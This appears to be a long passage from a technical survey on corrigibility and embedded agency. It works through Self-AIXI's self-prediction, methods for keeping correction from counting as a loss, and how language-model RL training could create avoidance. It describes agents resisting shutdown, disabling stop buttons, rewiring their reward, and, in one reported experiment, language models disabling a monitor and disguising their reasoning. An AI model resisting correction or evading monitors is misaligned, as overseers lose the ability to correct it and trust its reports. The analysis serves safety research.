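Self-prediction can protect an agent from a mistake that AIXI would keep making. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms scrambles its decisions. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it behaves badly there and stay out.

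### An early forecast of poor play

The forecast can also be wrong in a way that keeps the agent from correcting it. Suppose Self-AIXI is at the two doors and knows which button in the room wins. It considers two policies that it might be following, which differ only in the room, where one always presses the winning button and the other never does. If it gives the first policy a weight of 30%, it values the room at 3 and takes the easy door, which is worth 4.

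If the agent entered the room, it would press the winning button, because it always takes the action with the highest value. A single visit would rule out the second candidate and raise the value of the room to 10. But the agent learns nothing about which candidate is right by taking the easy door, so the weights never change. This self-pessimism comes from the agent's initial beliefs, whereas in Gaskett's method the designer sets it.

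Wyeth gives a similar case, "sink or swim". An agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to get from one island to another. Once in the water, it could choose to swim or to sink, so if it isn't sure that it will choose to swim, it may never jump in. An agent that planned the whole crossing in advance wouldn't have this problem, but it also couldn't account for radiation that scrambles its decisions.

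### The disputed proof

Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that the expected difference between AIXI's value and Self-AIXI's shrinks to zero as Self-AIXI gains experience. They also tested simplified versions that a computer can run. Self-prediction did better than planning in three environments and equally well in two.

The theorem depends on two conditions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy must be on its list of candidates. The second, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", is that the optimality gap after the worst possible next action must, on average, be at most slightly larger than the gap after the action the agent takes. If γ is 0.9, it can be at most about 11% larger.

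The two-door example violates this condition if we calculate the gap from the forecast, as the proof does. The easy door ends the run, so the gap after it is 0. In the room, the forecast gives 3 and optimal play would give 10, so the gap is 7. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds for Self-AIXI in all but exotic cases, but an agent that is unsure about its own later choices doesn't seem exotic.

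Wyeth objects that they never show a list of candidates that includes Self-AIXI, and that the second condition essentially assumes the conclusion. That condition amounts to assuming that the agent already knows it will swim if it jumps in.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) filled the first gap in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They use a reflective oracle to construct a list of policies that includes Self-AIXI. The oracle is a hypothetical device that lets programs predict their own behaviour without contradiction, partly by letting them choose at random between equally good actions. They don't address the second condition, and they note that nobody has shown it to hold for any list of policies and environments.

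Wyeth tried to replace an earlier theorem with a clearer one, under which an agent should be nearly optimal if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing the best next action. Wyeth has since marked the new theorem as broken, because the agent may still underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that Self-AIXI seeks power, meaning situations where its actions can control many different outcomes. They treat the disputed convergence as proved. They also add a term to the agent's objective that pulls its forecast towards the optimal policy, so their argument doesn't directly apply to the original agent.

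### The repair by exploration

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the second condition by making Self-AIXI explore. The agent acts at random with a small fixed probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q^ζ. They prove that it eventually gets close to optimal and stays there, provided its own policy and the true environment are on its lists. How close it gets depends on the exploration rate.

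Exploration at the two doors eventually gets the agent into the room. If the exploration rate is 10% and the room has two buttons, the first candidate now wins 95% of the time and the second 5%, because the agent sometimes presses a button at random. The agent initially forecasts a 32% chance of success, which is still too low for it to choose the hard door. After one successful visit the forecast rises to 85%, and the agent starts to prefer the hard door.

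The proof extends this to longer tasks. Because the agent explores at every step, any sequence of actions has some chance of occurring, so a lasting error in the forecast would eventually show up in the data. That chance can be extremely small, though. Kim and Lee give explicit settings for a related agent, AIQI, which predicts its own returns directly instead of modelling the environment and itself separately. Their guarantee that AIQI gets within 0.1 of the optimal value, on a scale from 0 to 1 with γ at 0.9, requires an exploration rate of at most 0.1%, and the proof uses a horizon of almost 40 steps. With two possible actions at each step, the chance of a particular sequence of that length can be less than 10⁻¹²⁵. The theorem therefore shows that the agent will eventually recover from a pessimistic forecast, but not that it will recover soon enough to be useful.

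Exploration is also dangerous for the swimmer. A random jump would let it discover that it swims, but another random action in the water could make it sink. An agent that has drowned would still count as optimal, like Lattimore and Hutter's agent in a "hell" state.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to find a good policy when it learns from a history that another policy produced, even when some other agent could learn to act optimally from the same history. AIQI learns which actions were best for the policy that produced the history. If that policy succeeded in the room 30% of the time, AIQI may value the room at 3 even if it would succeed much more often itself.

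### The cosmic-ray problem

An agent's predictions about its own behaviour can mislead it even if they are all accurate. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, describes an agent that expects to take a good action only if a cosmic ray has hit its hardware and made it malfunction. The agent then concludes that the action would turn out badly, because it would be malfunctioning at the time.

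Suppose a working agent would win in the room 90% of the time and a malfunctioning one 10% of the time. A cosmic ray causes a malfunction in one choice out of a million. A malfunctioning agent takes the hard door half the time, while a working agent never takes it. The agent can't tell whether it is malfunctioning.

There are two ways to estimate the value of the hard door:

- A conditional estimate is the expected return given that the agent takes the action. Only a malfunctioning agent takes the hard door, so the estimate is 1.
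- A causal estimate is the expected return if the action happens and everything that it doesn't affect stays as it was. Choosing a door doesn't cause a malfunction, and the agent is almost certainly working, so the estimate is almost exactly 9.

An agent that uses the conditional estimate takes the easy door. This confirms its belief that it takes the hard door only when it malfunctions, so accurate self-knowledge will not change its mind.

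If the working agent also explored by taking the hard door at random once in a million choices, only a third of its visits would follow a malfunction, and the conditional estimate would rise to about 6.3. This works only if the agent returns to its normal policy once it is in the room. If it explored in long bursts, it would instead learn how well it does when it acts at random.

The causal estimate requires the agent to know what causes what. In the cosmic-ray case, a malfunction leads the agent into the room, whereas in Wyeth's example, the radiation in the room causes the malfunction, so a causal estimate should take it into account. A record of visits that went badly looks the same in both cases. Exploration helps the agent tell them apart because a random choice of room doesn't depend on whether the agent was already malfunctioning.

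The definition of Self-AIXI leaves some doubt about whether its estimates are causal or conditional. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one equation in the original paper doesn't update the forecast on the action under consideration, which would make the agent's estimate for its next action causal. They think Catt and colleagues meant to include this update, which would make the estimate conditional. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows a policy that always takes the easy door but would win in the room. It gives the other 1% to a policy that always takes the hard door and then loses. Without the update, the agent values the hard door at 9.9. The update lowers this value to 0, because only the losing policy would have taken the hard door.

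Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) defend conditional estimates in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions together with everything else they will observe. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal estimate favours defecting, since neither copy's choice affects the other's. With a conditional estimate, an agent that considers cooperating expects its copy to cooperate too, so it cooperates. This reasoning goes wrong in the cosmic ray example but helps here, because an agent's choice is good evidence of what its copy will do.

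Conditional estimates can also make an agent undervalue help. Suppose an agent asks its supervisor for help only when its motor is jamming. Its average return is 2 when it asks and 5 when it carries on alone. The conditional estimate for asking is lower, even if the agent would have got 0 by carrying on alone with a jammed motor. Unless the agent can tell when its motor is jamming, it may learn to stop asking.

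### When other people predict the agent

People who deal with an agent also form expectations about its behaviour and act on them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so the car may learn that careful driving works better. But if every car of this type drives carefully and people know it, some drivers will cut in front of them, making careful driving slower and less safe than the experiment suggested.

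Bell and colleagues model such situations as decision processes in which the results depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. They name these processes after Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the person to leave the open one. In their simplified version, taking one box yields 10 if the closed box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both yields 15 or 5. The probability that the closed box is full equals the policy's probability of taking one box.

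The same numbers could describe a supervisor who trusts agents that are known to be careful and closely restricts the rest:

| | Supervisor trusts the agent | Supervisor restricts the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent acts carefully | 10 | 0 |
| Agent cuts corners | 15 | 5 |

If the agent's policy is to act carefully with probability p, the supervisor trusts it with probability p. Careful actions are then worth 10p on average, and cutting corners is worth 5 + 10p, which is 5 more for any p. But the average reward of the policy is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always be careful.

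A value learner that keeps exploring can't settle on a policy of always being careful. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it selects has the highest value given that the agent follows that policy. Always being careful isn't ratifiable, because occasionally cutting a corner would bring 15 instead of 10. The only ratifiable policy here is to always cut corners, which brings 5. The proof applies to both Q-learning, which is off-policy, and Sarsa, which is on-policy, so choosing one over the other doesn't help.

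Exploration, which corrected Self-AIXI's pessimistic forecast, causes the problem here. If the learner stopped exploring early enough, it could settle on always being careful, because it would never find out how much more it could get by cutting a corner.

Some learners never settle. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where it expects to find him. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death's chance of choosing a city equals the man's probability of being there, and the man gets 10 if he escapes and 0 if he doesn't. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time, which gives him 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner can't settle on that policy because it always favours one city. Once it favours Damascus, Death usually goes there, Aleppo starts to look better, and the learner switches.

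Learners that mix their actions more smoothly can do better. A softmax agent picks higher-valued actions more often, and favours them more strongly as its temperature setting falls. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which dying in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the agent reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each action equally often, and proved that a softmax agent will almost surely never settle on it, because learning pushes the agent away whenever it gets near. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, their learners kept switching between actions at longer and longer intervals.

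A learner could instead estimate the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners settle on the best policy they consider. With the supervisor above, that policy would be to always act carefully. But the Simulation-Oversight experiment, which used evolution strategies, showed that selecting whole policies isn't always safer.

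## How can training keep correction from counting as a loss?

An agent has a motive to avoid correction if it expects less reward after being corrected than if it carried on. Designers can keep this difference out of the agent's value estimates, give the agent extra reward to make up for it, or score its actions so that accepting a correction always rates higher than refusing one. They usually want the agent to keep accounting for its own expected mistakes, so the remedy should cancel only the effect of the correction.

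### Endings and cut-offs

Suppose a person halts a robot during training and the run stops there. The training program can record the halt as an ending, after which there was nothing left to collect, or as a cut-off, after which the task would have continued. If r is the last reward and s′ is the state the robot had reached, the update targets are:

Ending: r

Cut-off: r + γ · V(s′)

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends the second target for time limits. Training programs often reset a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps so that it meets varied situations, even though the designers want it to keep going indefinitely after training. A common mistake is to record the reset as an ending.

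The difference can reverse a robot's choice. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step outdoors and 0.6 per step indoors, with γ at 0.9. If nobody disturbs it, working outdoors is worth 10 and working indoors is worth 6. Now suppose that at every step outdoors there is a 10% chance that someone halts the robot and the run stops:

| How the program records a halt | Value outdoors | Value indoors | Robot's choice |
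| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ending | 5.3 | 6 | Indoors |
| Cut-off | 10 | 6 | Outdoors |

If training treats a halt as an ending, the outdoor value satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, because the robot collects later rewards only 90% of the time. If training treats a halt as a cut-off, the value satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × V, as if nobody ever halted the robot.

Pardo and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move carried a 1-point penalty, and every run stopped after three steps. A Q-learning agent that recorded these stops as endings always headed for the nearer reward, but one that recorded them as cut-offs learned to go for the larger reward from anywhere on the grid. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot in runs of only 200 steps. When the stops were recorded as cut-offs, it learned to hop for at least a million steps,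 or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change on other simulated bodies.

According to Pardo and colleagues, the method suits any early stop that the environment doesn't cause. They didn't test it on stops by people, which raise two problems. A timer can stop the robot anywhere, but people tend to halt a robot in particular places. If they halt it every time it reaches a certain spot, it never finds out what comes next, so V(s′) stays at its initial guess. The program also has to use the state from just before the halt. Otherwise, if the robot can observe that someone has switched it off, it will learn a low value for being switched off, and the cut-off target will still pass this loss back to earlier states.

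If the robot learns on-policy, V(s′) still includes its own mistakes, so cut-offs separate mistakes from corrections in the same way as Safe Sarsa.

### Discarding interrupted steps

Deleting every run that contains an interruption can bias what an agent learns, as an earlier example showed. A more careful program deletes only the interrupted steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues show why this can be necessary when several agents learn together, even if each one uses Q-learning.

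In their example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Both cars get rewards for reaching their destinations quickly and penalties for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely. It has learned to prevent Adam's interruptions even though nobody has ever interrupted it. As a result, Adam may be unable to brake when there is snow on the road.

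One solution is for each agent to keep a separate estimate for every combination of actions the group can take. An interruption changes which combination occurs but not what follows from it, so El Mhamdi and colleagues could prove that interruptions don't distort the updates. The drawback is the number of combinations, which is almost ten million in every state for ten cars with five actions each.

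Agents that track only their own actions need much less memory, but they mistake other agents' interruptions for chance. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. The second agent prefers 0 and picks it 95% of the time, so the first learns that 0 is worth 0.95. If an operator then makes the second agent pick 1 in 90% of rounds, choosing 0 earns the first agent a point only 9.5% of the time. Its estimate for 0 falls to about 0.1, and it switches to 1.

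El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this with a signal that indicates to every agent whether any of them was interrupted during a step. The agents discard the interrupted steps. In the matching game, the first agent would learn only from the 10% of rounds without an interruption. The second agent still picks 0 in 95% of those rounds, so the first agent's estimate would return to 0.95.

The proof requires that whether a step is interrupted doesn't depend on where it leads. If the program discarded every step that led to a particular dangerous state, the agents would learn that they could never reach that state. An operator who reacts to danger can still interrupt the next step, but the program must keep the step that led to the danger.

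Discarding also wastes data. If operators interrupt each of ten agents independently on 10% of steps, only 35% of steps remain. Although the remaining updates are unbiased, interruptions still affect which states the agents visit most. If the group could settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour, the interruptions may determine which one it reaches.

### Continuing the task in a simulation

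In *Enter the Matrix*, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison propose letting the agent keep collecting reward while people control its body. When someone presses the button, the robot's sensors switch to a virtual copy of its surroundings, and its commands move a virtual body. The agent continues its task in the simulation while the operator steers the real robot to safety.

Switching the agent straight back to the real robot afterwards would cause a loss, because the robot might be far from its work. The program therefore makes a non-learning copy of the agent to walk the robot back. The original stays in the simulation until the copy reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received.

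They tested this on a grid where the agent earned 10 points per step in one cell and lost 1 point per step anywhere else. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. A simulated person walked around pressing a button. After each press, the agent lost control of its body and ended up away from the rewarding cell. The agent could also walk to the button and disable it.

| Training | Score the agent recorded | Did it learn to disable the button? |
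| --- | --- | --- |
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Ordinary interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation and gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation and immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The score of 9,967 in the fourth row includes imaginary reward. The real robot spent 263 steps away from the rewarding cell, so it would have scored about 7,070 based on its true position. The immediate return in the last row worked only in that layout. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the penalty for being in other cells, the agent disabled the button every time with the immediate return but still left it alone with the gradual return.

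The method needs a simulation that the agent can't tell from reality. If the task were easier in the simulation, the agent would have a reason to get itself interrupted, and if it were harder, a reason to avoid interruption. Riedl and Harrison haven't proved that the method always works, and they say it offers no guarantee against an agent that can inspect and change its own code.

### Paying for the loss

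Designers can also let the agent see that it has lost reward and then give it enough reward to make up the difference. Armstrong (2010) proposed this in *Utility indifference* for an AI whose goal is too complicated for people to understand. A guard holds a detonator in case the AI turns against people. An AI that cared about the explosion would first have to take control of the detonator, but an indifferent one would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is more likely to succeed. The guard could then still stop it.

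Armstrong leaves the AI's utility u alone unless a chosen event happens, such as the detonation. If it does happen, the new utility is:

v = u − (average u if the event happens) + (average u if it doesn't)

The AI calculates both averages from the same history up to the event, so v is the same on average whether or not the event happens. Armstrong proved that the AI's earlier decisions don't depend on how likely the event is.

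In the hard room, this compensating reward equals the agent's gain from avoiding correction, V^π(s) − C(s). If the supervisor ends the run with no other reward, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time should get 3 and one that succeeds 80% of the time should get 8. A fixed compensating reward of 5 would make the weaker agent prefer to be stopped and the stronger one prefer to continue, so the amount has to rise as the agent improves. It also has to be based on V^π(s) rather than the optimal value of 10. Otherwise, the weaker agent would get 7 points more from a stop than from its own attempts, and its expected mistakes would lead it to seek interruption.

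*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the term, proves that a badly chosen reward has this effect in general. In its model, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent follows its normal goal if they don't press the button and gets a fixed reward for shutting down if they do.

Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 and the programmers press the shutdown button half the time. The agent can mislead them into pressing it only 10% of the time, or 90% of the time, but doing either lowers the normal goal's value to 9. The agent then prefers to prevent the press if shutting down is worth less than 7.75, and to cause it if shutting down is worth more than 10.25. As the loss from manipulation shrinks, both limits approach 10, so the value of shutting down must be set almost exactly there. Soares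 and colleagues warn that an agent that values shutdown too highly might do harm on purpose so that its programmers would shut it down.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend the payment to changes of goal. When the goal changes, the agent receives a single corrective reward:

corrective reward = best return under the old goal − expected return under the new goal

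The block-sorting robot expected 80 points over ten days from sorting blue blocks, and would earn 90 if its goal were corrected to sorting red ones. A corrective reward of −10 offsets the difference, so the robot expects 80 points whether or not it is corrected. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old goal until the change and for the new goal afterwards.

In one example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people who have them. Half of the visitors are adults, and people check only 1% of the robot's decisions. If the robot gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, it earns about 0.50 per visitor. If it gives them to everybody, it earns 0.99, because it can then serve more drinks. The corrective reward cancels what the robot expects to earn from drinks, which removes its reason to give wristbands to children.

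### No reason to keep the switch working

Like a safely interruptible agent, an agent that expects the same reward whether or not people shut it down has no reason to maintain the shutdown button. If the button breaks and the agent would lose half a point of reward by repairing it, the agent will leave it broken. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair such safety measures, or at least report that they are broken, and to build only new agents that also obey shutdown commands. Making up for the lost reward doesn't give the agent a motive to do either. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online explanation of the method, lists making the agent want to preserve the button as one aim of this research.

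Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the compensation rule itself. They suggest making the compensation slightly more generous so that the agent has a reason to keep the rule.

The effect of the compensating reward also depends on which future it is based on. Carey examines a simple version that gives the agent the reward it would expect once it had reached the state with the button. An agent may still expect more reward from a route that avoids this state, or from turning itself into an agent without a button. Carey suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

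Armstrong also noted that if the agent becomes certain beforehand that the event will happen, the average over cases where it doesn't happen becomes zero divided by zero. He recommended tying the event to something the agent can't predict or control, such as a quantum measurement. A person's decision to press a button doesn't meet that standard.

### Scoring the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different approach, which turns an existing goal into one that accepts changes. It has four parts:

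1. Every action now includes a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives through designated channels. An update can be a new goal or a shutdown. Refusing costs nothing.
2. The reward for an action is the return the agent predicts under the original goal if it takes that action and refuses updates. It gets this reward even if it accepts them.
3. The agent maximises only its next reward, so its discount factor is 0.
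4. It gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

In symbols, where Q is the predicted return under the original goal:

reward = Q(s, a and refuse) + δ if the agent accepts, or Q(s, a and refuse) if it refuses

Suppose an agent earns 10 for reaching a target through a corridor where people shut it down half the time. It can first press a button that prevents this, but the detour costs 2 points. With δ at 1, its options are worth:

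| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first and refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first and accept | 8 | 9 |

An agent that couldn't refuse would press the button under the original goal, because 8 is more than 5. Once the agent can refuse without penalty, the detour wastes 2 points. The transformed reward keeps that ranking of routes but makes accepting worth 1 point more than refusing on each route.

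Ignoring later rewards only removes the agent's reason to preserve its present goal so that it can collect more rewards later. In its task, the agent still accounts for the long-term results of each action, because the prediction already covers them.

In practice, a part of the agent's neural network called the critic learns the prediction from experience. As with virtual Sarsa, its estimate can leave out the supervisor's corrections and still account for the agent's own mistakes. If the agent succeeds in the hard room 30% of the time, an accurate critic values an attempt there at 3, even if a supervisor often steps in.

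### What the theorem requires

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions are the same as they would be if its goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through the designated channels. The original goal must be "basic", meaning that it places no value on which goal the agent has, which rules out a goal that rewards the agent for never changing its mind.

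Hudson also proves that, until the first request for an update, the agent performs as well under the original goal as an untransformed agent. This result requires the world to respond only to what the agent does, not to its goal. The condition fails when people predict an agent's behaviour and adjust their own, as in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb-like problems. Hudson expects these cases to favour corrigible agents, because people will be more willing to cooperate with them.

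Under the theorem, the agent has a reason to avoid preventing updates only when doing so reduces its reward. If the button in the last example were on the direct route and pressing it didn't reduce the reward, the agent would be indifferent to pressing it. If pressing it also saved a step, the agent would press it, since the prediction would be higher. Hudson acknowledges that agents may block a shutdown as a side effect and advises designers to ensure that disrupting their channels reduces the agent's reward at least slightly.

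The agent also needs a real ability to refuse for at least part of its training, so that it can learn what would happen if it did. Its designers hope it will never use this ability. Hudson suggests gradually making refusal less likely to work, but some risk remains while the agent is learning its new reward.

An extension of the method adds a penalty for creating agents that aren't corrigible. It assumes that designers can list the actions that create such agents.

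### Testing the transformation

Hudson's first experiment extends the off-switch environment. The agent has to cross two cells, each with a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown request. One request comes through a designated channel and the other doesn't. The designers want the agent to disable the second but accept the first. Hudson trained five versions 64 times each. With both cells active, they responded to the designated channel as follows:

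| Version | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The transformed agent had a 90% chance of receiving a shutdown request, and it accepted shutdown about that often. Removing the ability to refuse backfired, because most agents without it disabled the channel instead.

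The result for the shutdown reward of 128 probably reflects the training more than the incentive. Reaching the target was worth only 32, so these agents should have done everything they could to get shut down. Their training began with 512 demonstrations of an agent refusing shutdown, and the 1,024 runs that followed apparently weren't enough for them to discover the larger reward.

In the second experiment, an agent earns a point for every fruit it picks. Some unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it usually triggers an update that makes the agent pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted an update in 98% of runs and the standard agent in 5%. The agent that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit, so it received an update in only 30% of runs. A large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful,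 at 96%. Where fruit was scarce, that figure fell to 74%, while the transformed agent still reached 95%.

In the third experiment, Hudson gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) 64 programming tasks each, with tests they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A fourth model monitored their reasoning, and their code would not run if it discovered the cheating. When Hudson prompted the models to pass the tests without getting caught and gave them a command for disabling the monitor, they used the command on 73% of tasks on average. With a prompt based on the transformation, they used it on 1%. They cheated about as often with both prompts, but attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

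This experiment is weak evidence for the method. The second prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it. The drop from 73% to 1% therefore shows that they followed an explicit instruction. Hudson didn't test a prompt that simply told them to leave the monitor alone. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting, because the prompt didn't forbid it. Neither result shows what a model would learn if trained on the transformed reward.

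### Can a single reward be enough?

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that adjusting a single reward can't solve the whole problem. The paper considers agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, with γ above 0 and below 1, in environments with three features:

- The agent can shut itself down, after which it gets 0 forever.
- It can rewire its reward, after which it gets a constant that is more than twice the highest normal reward.
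- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi proves that no reward function satisfies all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every such environment. The agent resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0. It also prefers rewiring to doing its task. If the highest normal reward is 1, the reward after rewiring is 2.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, rewiring is worth 21 and the task is worth at most 10. The agent will even pass through a catastrophic state if that is the only way to reach a large enough reward.

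Much of the result comes from the second feature. An agent that values whatever reward signal it will receive, like the hedonistic agents in the previous section, will want to change the signal. An agent that judges the future by its present goal wouldn't want to, but it would still resist shutdown.

The result doesn't contradict Hudson's theorem, because Hudson's agent has a discount factor of 0 and gets its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. Rewiring therefore comes too late to raise that reward. The problem could still recur if the critic had learned from rewards recorded after an earlier rewiring, because it would predict a high return for rewiring again and the transformed agent would choose to rewire.

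Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: wait for human approval, preserve access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Each has a weight, and the weights must be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval.

Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An agent that waits for approval scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, causes the worst side effects and fails at the task. An agent that acts without approval scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better. The correction still reduces the agent's reward for the task, but the reward for deferring is larger than any such loss.

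This guarantee covers only a single decision. Over many steps, the agent might break a rule now to gain more later, so the penalty for breaking it has to exceed everything the agent could gain afterwards. In Nayebi's proof, raising the top weight can ensure this only if the discount factor γ is below 0.5. A reward ten steps away then counts for less than 0.1% of its full value. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. Nayebi's and Hudson's approaches both rely on limiting how much the agent cares about later rewards, although the critic's prediction still gives Hudson's agent foresight.

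Separate objectives don't remove the original difficulty either. Nayebi's agent adds up the five weighted scores, so it still maximises a single number at each step. The proof is for a game in which the agent can't overwrite those scores.

The usefulness of an agent that always waits for approval is limited by the judgment of the person who approves its actions. Nayebi gives an example where every action is worth −2 to people, shutting down is worth −1, and a careless supervisor approves everything. The agent meets all the requirements for corrigibility that apply to a single decision, but people would have been better off shutting it down.

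### Preparing for a stop and learning from it

As earlier examples showed, an agent that leaves corrections out of its estimates also doesn't prepare for them. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if an agent can't influence an event and gets the same fixed reward whenever it happens, the agent behaves as if the event were impossible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will switch an agent off before it finishes a report. Saving a draft takes 0.5 points off its score but would rescue 5 points' worth of work if it is switched off, an average benefit of 1 point. An agent that plans as if nobody will switch it off counts only the deduction and doesn't save.

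Agents that do take a stop into account prepare for it in whatever way earns the most reward. Pardo and colleagues also trained the one-legged robot for tasks with a real time limit, and told it how much time remained. The robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, although it would have fallen over if the run had continued.

Hudson suggests using the original goal to make sure a shutdown does no harm. A penalty for being shut down at a bad moment wouldn't work, because the agent makes its predictions as if it will refuse every shutdown. The designers would have to reward it for always being ready to stop, for example by penalising a warehouse robot for every step it spends carrying a heavy box on a ramp. The robot would then take a safer route even on days when nobody was going to stop it.

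The agent can also miss the reason for a correction. Suppose a supervisor always halts a robot just before it steps onto a wet ramp, where it would probably fall. If the program records the halt as a cut-off, the robot still counts the reward it expects from the top of the ramp onward, and that estimate may be high because the robot has never fallen there. If the robot carries on in a simulation with a dry ramp, it gets evidence that the ramp is safe. If it receives extra reward to make up for what it lost, it expects to do as well as if it had crossed. In each case the robot keeps heading for the ramp, like the safely interruptible robot that keeps going out in the rain, until the designers add the danger to its data or its reward.

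## Do the methods that train language-model agents produce this avoidance?

A language-model agent writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and other programs carry out any commands in that text. The state is everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Developers first train the model to imitate text, then usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The finished model picks tokens without using a value estimate, but its training often uses one, so an expectation of failure or interruption could still affect what the model learns.

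### The advantage

The reinforcement learning is usually a policy-gradient method. After each attempt at a task, the training program makes the actions in it more or less likely, depending on a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that many of these methods use a score called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The action's value and the average are both on-policy, so they include the agent's later mistakes. If an agent in the hard room presses the right button 30% of the time, the room is worth 3. The right button then has an advantage of 7, and a wrong one has an advantage of −3. These advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the agent presses each button.

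If the agent starts in the room, training therefore only shifts probability from the wrong buttons to the right one. The room's low value doesn't teach the agent to avoid the room, because the program subtracts the same 3 from every action. Similarly, a model doesn't learn to avoid a hard task that someone assigns to it, because the task is part of the state and the model can't make it less likely.

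At the fork, the agent does have a choice. If it takes each door half the time, the fork is worth 3.5, so the easy door has an advantage of 0.5 and the hard door has an advantage of −0.5. Training makes the agent less likely to take the hard door because its expected mistakes lower that door's value.

### PPO's critic

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, estimates V^π with a critic, which learns to predict the return from each point in the text. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the method, which also limits how far each update can move the policy. In *TPPO* (2026), a variant, the critic learns from final outcomes scored 0 or 1, so it estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem.

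Suppose this estimate is 0.3, and the model writes a line that raises it to 0.5. With no discounting and no reward until the end, the line has an estimated advantage of 0.2. If the next line contains an error that lowers the estimate to 0.1, its estimated advantage is −0.4.

*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that most developers discard the critic after training. Liu and colleagues kept it and used it to search among possible continuations of a text. When the task was to continue a negative opening in a positive way, this raised the success rate by 34 percentage points. An agent built like this would consult an on-policy value estimate whenever it wrote something, so expected failure could affect its choices directly. In an ordinary model, expected failure could affect choices only through what the policy learned during training.

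### GRPO's group average

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, doesn't need a critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

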